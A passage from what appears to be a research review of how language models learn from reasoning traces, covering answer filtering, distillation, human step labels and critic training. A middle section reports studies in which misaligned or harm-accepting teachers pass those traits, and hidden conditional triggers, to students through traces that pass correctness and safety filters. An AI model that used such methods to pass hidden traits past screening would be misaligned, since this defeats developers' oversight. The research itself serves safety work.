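More recent evidence suggests that knowing the answer does little to improve the quality of the steps. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small commercial models with and without the correct answer in the prompt. When the models had to find faulty steps, 11 of 12 comparisons showed no significant difference, and the twelfth showed a negligible one. When the models wrote their own reasoning, the scores improved consistently on only one of four datasets. These tests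 did not single out problems that the models had failed, so they are only indirect evidence about rationalisation.

### Filtering without an answer key

Some filters need no known answers. One samples several traces and treats the most common answer as correct. This works well against random mistakes, which rarely lead to the same answer. It fails on the misconceptions that Deng and colleagues found, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

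A model can also give the same answer consistently while reasoning badly. Jang and colleagues found many faulty traces even behind the answers their model gave most consistently. In their example, a question asks for the temperature of water whose molecules form a rigid lattice. A trace correctly chooses 0°C, but only because it calls all the other options, including 32°C, boiling points. A model trained on this trace might later claim that water boils at 32°C.

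The alternative also asks the model how likely the reasoning is to be correct, and trains it to prefer traces that score well on both reasoning and answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on GPQA from 32.4% to 35.5%, compared with 33.7% for agreement alone. On hard competition problems, agreement alone scored slightly higher, at 25.1% against 24.6%.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) relies entirely on a model's judgement of its own work. The model writes up to eight solutions to each question and checks each one in three stages, for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and overall correctness. In the strictest version, it runs each stage five times, and a solution must pass all 15 checks.

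Requiring a solution to pass all 15 checks can discard many correct ones. If each check independently passes a correct solution 95% of the time, only 46% of correct solutions pass all 15. Repeating the checks removes mistakes that the model detects only some of the time, but not those it always misses. Lee and Liang found that strict checking worked best with many candidate solutions, because with fewer candidates, too few survived to train on.

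With the strictest settings, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters gained 10.0 percentage points on one mathematics competition and 6.7 on another. The paper's headline gain of 16.7 points for mathematics appears to be the sum of these two gains. Its figures for science (11.1) and code (8.3) also cover two tests each, so the average gain per test may be about half as large. Training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse at code than it was before training.

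A formal verifier doesn't rely on the model's judgement. When it is sound, $g$ is 0, so no invalid proof survives, however weak the model is. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses *self-play*, in which a system generates its own challenges. One part invents programming problems with formal specifications, and another learns from solutions that a verifier has proved correct. The system solved up to 9.6 times as large a share of problems on the first attempt as the baselines did, though a ratio this large can also reflect a low starting point. Removing either the formal verification or the adjustment of problem difficulty made the results substantially worse.

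Even with a perfect verifier, self-play can stall because of how it chooses problems. Jiang studies a mathematical model in which problems form a branching network, with chains of $L$ steps between branches. The prover may forget anything outside its current training problems. If the system chooses each new problem by a random step from the last one, progress can stop even when the training error is at most $\tfrac{3}{2}(1 - 2^{-1/(2L)})^2$. If it also stores the previous problem and avoids stepping back, progress continues despite errors up to $1 - 2^{-1/L}$. For $L = 10$, these limits are about 0.17% and 6.7%. They apply to the worst possible prover on an artificial network, but they suggest that keeping a record of earlier problems helps.

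### Does filtering improve the trained model?

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested many ways of preparing training data, and none of their answer filters clearly helped. For each test, they collected 63,200 answers, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, filtered them, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 of those that remained. For mathematics data, the average scores on eight benchmarks were:

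| Filter | Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9% |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6% |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer correct | 31,600 | 40.0% |

Random selection is the fair comparison because it uses the same amount of data as the other filters. But none of these filters used an answer key, and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker at reasoning than DeepSeek-R1, so it may have rejected correct solutions that it couldn't follow.

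An earlier version of the dataset did use answer matching to check mathematics traces and tests to check code. This checking lowered the average score of the trained 7-billion-parameter model from 45.0% to 41.9%, but raised that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 62.1% to 64.5%. Guha and colleagues do not establish why the effect differed.

How a filter compares answers can also matter a good deal. A filter that used a language model to compare them kept 114,000 examples, and the model trained on those examples scored 44.0% on a 2025 mathematics competition. A rule-based program kept 83,000, and the resulting score was 22.7%. The program may have rejected many correct answers written in an unexpected form. Checking final answers also works badly for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. Removing proof questions from the dataset lowered the average score from 41.9% to 39.4%.

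These results seem to conflict with Lee and Liang's finding that unfiltered code solutions made a model worse. The source of the traces probably explains much of the difference. In the OpenThoughts experiments, a stronger model wrote the traces, so even one with a wrong answer could contain steps useful for training the smaller model. A model trained on its own unfiltered traces gets only examples of what it already tends to write, with no signal about which attempts to repeat.

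## What does a model learn from traces written by a stronger model?

The OpenThoughts experiments used distillation, with DeepSeek-R1 as the main *teacher* and smaller models as the *students*. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), distilling the long traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1 has become the main way to teach small models to reason.

When no program can write the solutions, distillation is usually the cheapest source of traces. A developer pays for each answer once and can then train any number of models on it. The teacher can also solve problems that the student would fail at every attempt. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

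### Access to the teacher's traces

Leading developers often show users a summary of a model's trace and withhold the raw text. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models, as AsiaOne reports.

Hiding a model's traces only partly protects it from distillation. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) distils from teachers without access to their chain of thought, and its students beat the original models in all 16 combinations of student, teacher and benchmark. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the teacher's answer and generates a new trace for it in the style of the student's model family. But traces written by a model that has already seen the answer can be poor training data. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), they lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark by 16.2 percentage points.

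Developers could also alter the traces they do show to make them less useful to copy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured which sentences of a trace receive most of a network's attention, the weight it gives to earlier text. After distillation, the student's attention matched the teacher's more closely, which suggests that disrupting the sentences that receive the most attention could work.

Distillation has also become a dispute between governments. In September 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said distillation is common practice worldwide. A US official told reporters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap,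 while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation itself is not illegal, but US officials have warned that some ways of collecting outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

### Why a correct trace may not suit the student

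The strongest available teacher is not always the best one. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests whether a student can use a correct trace by giving the student the first part and counting how often it reaches the right answer from there. A student may fail from a point where the teacher could easily continue.

Long traces are also difficult because the student continues the teacher's text during training but its own text afterwards. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) explains that if the two differ in style, small deviations build up until the student reaches situations its training data never covered. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of taking the student outside what the data covered, only about 13% of 200-step traces stay within it. The paper's remedy is to have the teacher write several correct traces and keep the one the student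 could most easily have produced.

It is less clear which features of a trace the student learns from. *Stepwise-Querying* cites an experiment in which traces with wrong answers still taught long reasoning, while shuffling or deleting the steps did more harm. But *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which distillation still helped when the steps were shuffled, and even when the traces were cut down to a few key tokens. Trace length may explain the conflict, since order probably matters more in a long derivation than in a short justification. Either way, a student seems able to benefit from a trace without learning to get each claim right.

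### Better answers with worse steps

Jiang and colleagues tested this with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two traces for each of 10,178 training questions. It first answered without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept the traces that reached it. If it got a question wrong five times in a row, they showed it the correct answer and asked it to reason towards it. These answer-hinted traces made up 4.3% of the training data.

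The student was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. It learned from the traces through *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

On 1,273 test questions, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.1% with a majority vote over 64 answers. Its confidence also became a better predictor of whether it was right.

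The share of the student's steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, although only 17.3% of the teacher's own steps contained one. Averaged question by question, the increase was 16.1 percentage points. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged one trace per question, step by step, with instructions to consider only the facts and ignore tone and confidence. A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong, so these figures do not mean that half of the student's individual claims were false.

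In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after distillation. But while ruling out another option, the distilled student confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it.

Two clinical experts independently rated the same 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Both found errors in a larger share of the distilled student's steps than of the original student's (35.8% versus 22.8% for one expert, 36.6% versus 23.7% for the other). The experts agreed on 81.6% of the steps, and most of the errors they marked were medically false claims.

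Even on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. If a developer kept only the student's traces with right answers to train another model, those traces would therefore contain more errors than they would have before distillation.

Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of making the gap disappear:

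- When the judge did not have the answer key, the share of wrong steps rose from 28.8% to 46.2%.
- The original student often wrote numbered lists, and the distilled one wrote smoother prose. After a model swapped the two styles, the average gap was 18.6 points.
- Dividing every trace into sentences, or into blocks of equal length, left gaps of 13.4 and 15.2 points.
- Two other judges also found more errors after distillation, with gaps of about 8 points when told to ignore tone.

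The other judges' results are weaker support than they seem, because those judges left more than half of the steps undecided. If all of those steps were correct, the gap would be less than 2 points. Kimi-K2.6 left few steps undecided, and its gap stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as right or wrong.

The answer-hinted traces had a large effect for how few there were. When Jiang and colleagues trained another student without them, the average gap on 500 test questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 points, so the hinted traces seem to account for about a quarter of the increase. But they came from questions the teacher kept getting wrong, so removing them also removed examples of the hardest questions. The researchers also trained each student only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

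Training on traces from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised majority-vote accuracy less, to only 78.8%. The share of wrong steps also rose less, to 41.1%, which was about half the increase under the stronger teacher. This happened even though 11.0% of the weaker teacher's traces were answer-hinted.

### Where the effect shrinks or reverses

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students. The figures below come from samples of 500 MedQA questions, with one trace per question:

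| Student | Right answers, before and after | Wrong steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students show smaller increases. Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved on both measures, apparently because it had so much medicine left to learn. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, though, because the judge left 14.9% of them undecided after distillation, compared with 0.1% before. If all the undecided steps were wrong, the error rate would be 56.7%, within a fraction of a point of the rate before distillation.

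The MedQA-trained Qwen3-8B also made more errors on two other sets of medical questions. On one of them, MedMCQA, the share of wrong steps rose from 32.2% to 49.5% with no gain in accuracy.

Outside medicine, the effect was much smaller. On school science questions, a separately trained student's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%, and its share of wrong steps barely changed, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed at about 92.5% while wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues do not count the mathematics result as a replication, because the teacher's steps contained more errors than the original student's. After training, however, the student made more errors than even the teacher.

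### Why the answer and the steps can come apart

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that a short answer does little to constrain a long justification. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits of information, while a medical trace contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and rival diagnoses. Most of those claims could be false without changing the chosen option. The answer is a better check on the steps in arithmetic, as STaR's addition problems showed.

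A small shift in the student's preferences can also improve its answers substantially. Distillation changed 159 majority votes from wrong to right, and in 123 of those the right option had already been the runner-up. It changed 40 others from right to wrong.

The form of an expert's reasoning is easier to copy than the knowledge behind it. A student model can learn from a few thousand examples that doctors write "the absence of X makes Y unlikely", but filling in X and Y correctly takes medical knowledge that the examples only partly supply. After distillation, the student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, so readers could not tell from its wording that the steps had become less reliable.

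This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Medicine and school science differ in many ways besides how tightly the answer constrains the steps, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they have not identified the full cause.

### Traits that pass a correctness filter

A student can also pick up traits of its teacher that have nothing to do with the problems. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, which had been trained in a way that made it give harmful responses. They had it write chain-of-thought traces and filtered the traces for correctness. Students trained on the remaining traces became misaligned too.

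Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that how much misalignment transfers from teacher to student depends heavily on the training data. Their misaligned teachers gave harmful responses to 83.3% of test prompts on average. A student trained on the teachers' screened answers to varied everyday requests gave harmful responses to 57.6%. The rate was 25.6% when the student trained on solutions to mathematics problems instead, up from 6.7% before training. Some of that rise could come from fine-tuning itself, because the 6.7% baseline is for a model with no further training.

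In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transfer depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that correct reasoning traces can carry a trait between different base models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered ordinary science questions, and the researchers kept only correct responses to questions that both could answer.

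The students then faced scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal only by risking harm to people. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harm 31.0% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, from a different model family, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and the choice of teacher had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests.

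The signal is hard to find by reading the traces. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often in ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between the two Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce the gaps by a similar amount. Having another model rewrite the traces did not remove the effect. Later safety training had mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the students much less cautious. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, made them more cautious, but those that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those that had learned from the unmodified one.

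### How common is hidden transfer?

Most experiments on hidden transfer use sequences of numbers instead of reasoning traces. In a typical test, researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and check whether a student trained on those lists names the cat as its favourite animal. Results vary widely, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer by this method in only one of four models.

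Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappears when training updates all of the student's parameters. It also usually faded when the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed part of this result after tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. With 25,800 number sequences, a student answered "cat" 87% of the time with the smallest LoRA update and 3% with full training. But they also found that more data strengthens transfer, and that full training needs vastly more data than a small LoRA update to produce it, so calling the effect an artifact of LoRA goes too far. The students in Tang and Yen's experiments also used LoRA, so their results may overstate the effect of full training on the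 same traces.

More data can also make the transferred trait more specific. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, tested 16 animals. With 1,000 examples, the teacher's animal stood out above all the alternatives in 2 cases, and with 40,000 it did in 14. A small pilot may therefore miss a trait that appears when a developer trains on the full dataset.

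Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that skills and conditional habits can transfer too, at least between copies of the same base model. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on that teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names. In both cases the trait was weaker in the student than in the teacher. Conditional traits are especially easy to miss because a test has to include the right trigger.

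Filtering can create a signal of its own. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a safety filter removed between 39% and 84% of the outputs from teachers with unsafe habits, but almost none from ordinary teachers. In one case, outputs for only 22 of 60 prompts survived. The remaining examples may all look harmless while the mix of prompts still reflects the teacher's habit. Heavy filtering doesn't fully explain the transfer, because larger models showed it even when the filter kept most of the data. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

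Traits can also transfer when the student trains on none of the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues, and Tang and Yen, found this in *on-policy distillation*, where the student writes its own responses and the teacher only scores their tokens. Developers therefore need to test the teacher's behaviour before distillation and the student's afterwards, as well as checking the traces.

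## What do human-written solutions and human step labels add?

People can write solutions for a model to imitate, label the steps of solutions that a model has written, or grade whole proofs. Only the written solutions give the model new text, because labels and grades just help developers choose among texts that models already produce.

### Writing, labelling and grading

Much of this research uses human solutions from GSM8K, which has about 7,500 school word problems for training, and MATH, which has 7,500 competition problems. Each problem comes with a worked solution. Uesato and colleagues note that a solution takes hundreds of tokens of human writing, while a bare answer takes one to four. Two people can solve the same problem in different valid ways, so agreement between writers means little.

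Labelling steps takes less writing but still requires mathematical skill. Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in model solutions where three of the researchers had already agreed on the answer. They hired the 21 who found enough of these mistakes and paid them at least a living wage. These annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. To save money, they labelled only solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong. The researchers later dropped four annotators who often disagreed with the others, which removed 21% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

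On solutions labelled twice, the remaining annotators chose the same first mistake 92% of the time. On a separate set of solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole trace was correct. The second figure is much weaker than it looks, because raters who accept most traces often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c},$$

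where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_c$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.915 for the first mistake and only 0.34 for the right-answer traces. The second value implies chance agreement of about 80%, which two raters would reach if each accepted 89% of traces at random. Human labels are therefore least reliable on traces with right answers, which are also the ones where a final-answer check cannot detect a mistake.

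Later projects use more annotators per trace. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a set of 3,400 solutions in which annotators marked the first error. It added annotators to each solution until three agreed, up to a maximum of five. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers science and logic, and required its science annotators to have a degree in the subject and pass a test. All three annotators agreed on 72 to 92% of its solutions, depending on the field.

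Grading whole proofs takes rarer expertise. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five people with experience of the Putnam competition or national olympiads scored proofs from 0 to 7. They used each problem's marking scheme as a guide, since a proof may take an unexpected route. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one person, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) only had to call each proof correct or incorrect and explain why. They flagged fewer than 3% of verdicts as uncertain.

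### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues compared what human solutions and human step labels contribute on GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. Annotators then looked for faulty steps in solutions with right answers.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
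|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own right-answer traces | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Model's own right-answer traces | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The model's own traces came from the STaR loop of sampling and filtering. In one trace, the model has to find how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly works out that he uses six a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies by two to get the right answer, 12.

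Models trained on human solutions got the final answer right about as often as those trained without them, but made far fewer faulty steps. Human step labels added little further improvement, since a reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as one trained on step labels. Its judgements matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps seldom lead to correct answers.

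Reinforcement learning gave similar results. Starting from human solutions, training against the answer-based reward model left faulty steps in 3.4% of right-answer traces, compared with 3.8% for the step-based reward model.

These percentages are rough because each comes from 200 problems and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The small differences between the best systems are therefore not meaningful.

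### PRM800K and the labels that followed

Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels, roughly 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues collected. The labels cover model-written solutions to the harder MATH problems. Process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on these problems, and the best system solved 78% of a representative set of test problems. Lightman and colleagues also found that *active learning*, which selects the most informative solutions for people to label, made the labels much more effective.

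Problem difficulty may explain much of the difference between the two results. In *ProcessBench*, annotators found a faulty step in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, so an answer label there is nearly as good as a label for the whole trace. The share was 18.8% for MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems. Those solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier. Yeadon and colleagues found a share of 16% for hard physics questions in 2026, which suggests that newer models make fewer such errors, though the subjects differ.

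Human step labels are expensive, and even more so in law and medicine than in mathematics, as *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes. Many developers therefore use *Monte Carlo estimation*. A model continues the solution $k$ times from the step in question, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. In the notation of *SCAN* (2025), the score of step $t$ is

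$$\hat{c}_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(r^{(i)}, a^*),$$

where $J$ is 1 if continuation $r^{(i)}$ ends in the known answer $a^*$ and 0 otherwise.

This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is valid. For example, after the false line 198 = 3 × 54 + 18 from the faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, nearly every continuation will divide 54 by 18 and report the right answer, so the false line gets a score close to 1. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a related failure in which the model later notices and corrects the mistake, so the wrong step still gets a high score. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a model can finish correctly from a valid step only 5% of the time, there is a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a score of zero.

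*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of step labels by training a verifier on each and testing it on *ProcessBench*. PRM800K's human labels gave the best result with the least data. Labels from a model acting as judge came second, and Monte Carlo labels came last despite having the largest dataset. On the hardest problems, even the verifier trained on human labels found the first error in only 29.8% of the faulty solutions, though it accepted 86.3% of the error-free ones.

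Models and programs have since taken over much of the labelling:

- In *PRO-Step* (2026), a model labelled the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers checked 50 traces by hand and agreed with 84% of its step labels. In a separate audit with leading models, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.12 for steps of reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether the text added anything new and useful.
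- *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) starts from symbolic chains of reasoning, so a program can decide whether each step follows from the ones before it.
- *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites a 2026 method by Kamoi and colleagues that replaces human annotation with formal verification tools.

Label errors harm some verifiers more than others. *Rethinking Reward Models* flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random, which made a verifier that outputs only a score much worse. A verifier that writes out an analysis first was more robust, at least in mathematics.

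Models now grade whole proofs too, and researchers use human grades to test how well they do it. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people graded 840 proofs by 14 models. The models' average grades from an automatic grader had a correlation with the human averages of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averages can hide many grading mistakes on individual proofs, and the paper recommends that people keep checking these. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested graders that cost 4 to 100 times less than leading models. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three of these cheaper models passed. The cheaper models also received a correct proof and a grading rubric, so the method reduces expert work but doesn't eliminate it.

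### How people bias the data

Human solutions leave out steps. A person may write "by Euclid's algorithm, the GCD is 18" and expect the reader to fill in the divisions. A model that imitates this learns to state results without deriving them. Step labels don't correct the problem, because annotators can only label steps that are written down.

Conventions also affect what counts as an error. Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen traces that reached the right answer but that annotators had marked as faulty. The researchers considered one of these traces correct. Its annotator had apparently objected to a blank line before the final answer.

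Most annotation schemes stop at the first error. Uesato and colleagues labeled every step before the first major mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect. In the faulty version of Euclid's algorithm, this rule labels the last line, 54 = 3 × 18, as incorrect although the equation is true. A program that judges each step given the previous ones could accept the same line. The rule also works poorly for models that try an idea, reject it and start again, as in some of Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, because every step after the rejected idea would count as wrong.

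Fluent writing can hide mistakes from annotators, just as a plausible explanation can mislead a user. The low agreement on traces with right answers is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the errors were subtle. Jiang and colleagues hid the source of the text from the clinicians who rated medical steps. This prevents annotators from favouring a particular model but doesn't make fluent writing easier to check.

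Annotators may also rely on AI. After several hundred proofs, the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* began to see summaries written by the model o4-mini. The researchers checked whether the judges' verdicts then moved closer to o4-mini's and found no significant change. The test is sensible but could miss a small effect. The dataset behind *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) contains only human grades, but its creators discourage training on it because they intend it for testing.

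Even a perfect human solution explains only why the answer is right, not how a particular model reached it, because its writer was not describing the model. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about all written traces, since most of a model's reasoning happens in its network's internal activity.

Claims about "human" reasoning in a trained model therefore need checking. In *From Prediction to Justification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to align a model's explanations of sentiment in reviews with human reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the initial examples, and the reward covered only the format, the use of connecting words such as "therefore", and whether the label was correct. It never compared the model's reasons with a person's.

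### When wrong answers teach more than human solutions

Correct human solutions are not always the best text to imitate. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, fine-tuned small models on three kinds of traces:

- solutions written by people
- traces by a larger model that reached the right answer
- traces by the larger model that reached a wrong answer

The larger model, usually Gemma-2-27B, wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and a program sorted them by final answer. The researchers then drew one right-answer and one wrong-answer trace per problem where both existed. On GSM8K, the larger model gave wrong answers so rarely that there were only 594 wrong-answer traces, so all three training sets had 594 examples. The table shows the best test accuracy that each student reached during training:

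| Student and test | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | none exist | 16% | 36% |
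| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | none exist | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | none exist | 18% | 34% |

For the Gemma and Llama students, traces with wrong answers were better training data than correct human solutions. The same was true for all three smaller students on a set of Python programming tasks. This is partly because the human solutions helped so little. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama did no better after training on them than before training with four worked examples in the prompt. Qwen was already strong at mathematics and gained little from any of the traces.

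Chandra and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the larger model's text is closer to what the students would write themselves. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on the larger model's traces, so the human text was harder for it to predict. Second, a trace with a wrong answer can contain many good steps. In a hand check of ten wrong-answer traces by Gemma-2-27B, six had only minor problems. Of ten right-answer traces, four had seriously wrong reasoning.

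To test the first explanation, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions while keeping the logic. MATH accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, above the 34% from right-answer traces. This supports the idea that wording matters, but the paraphrases were only slightly easier to predict, with perplexity falling from 3.996 to 3.873. Some of the gain may also come from formatting, because the paraphrase in the published example ends with the exact answer format specified in the test prompt and the human solution does not.

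A further experiment shows that correctness still matters a good deal. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write deliberately absurd solutions. One, about how many lemons make four gallons of lemonade, multiplies by the square root of 24 for no reason. They mixed these with right-answer traces and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixture:

| Share of absurd traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
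|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The absurd traces were about as easy for the student to predict as the good ones, with starting losses of 0.59 and 0.57. Destroying the reasoning lowered the student's score by 15 points with little change in predictability, while rewording the human solutions raised it by 3. For this model, correctness mattered more than distribution, contrary to the paper's subtitle.

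Results on Countdown support the same conclusion. The task is to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers, such as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42 = 57. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy after training on right-answer traces and 16% after training on wrong-answer traces. A model can still learn most of the method from a nearly correct solution to a word problem, but a failed Countdown attempt never shows the combination that works. Even so, training on wrong-answer traces beat the 6% that Gemma-2-2B scored with four worked examples and no training.

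The advantage of wrong-answer traces over human solutions on MATH is also small. Across five training runs, Gemma-2-2B averaged 16.2% with human solutions and 18.3% with wrong-answer traces, a difference of about ten questions on a 500-question test. The runs agreed closely, but they all used the same questions. Reporting the best accuracy during training also favours runs whose accuracy fluctuates. For Llama on MATH, wrong-answer traces had the higher peak, but human solutions had the higher average over training (17% against 15%). The largest student had only 9 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models.

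All these scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the students' steps became more or less valid. The medical distillation experiment showed that steps can get worse while answers improve.

### Learning from experts without a verifier

For tasks such as essay writing, there may be many expert examples but no answer key and no program that can check a new attempt. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use the examples to train a critic alongside the model. Training works as follows:

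1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic sees this answer next to the expert's, without being told which is which, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for picking the expert's answer, and the model earns one when the critic picks the model's. Both get a partial reward for a tie.

One network plays both roles. The critic also keeps training on old answers, because otherwise the model cycles through the same few ways to fool it.

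| Task and model size | Imitating expert answers | Critic | RLVR with a real verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

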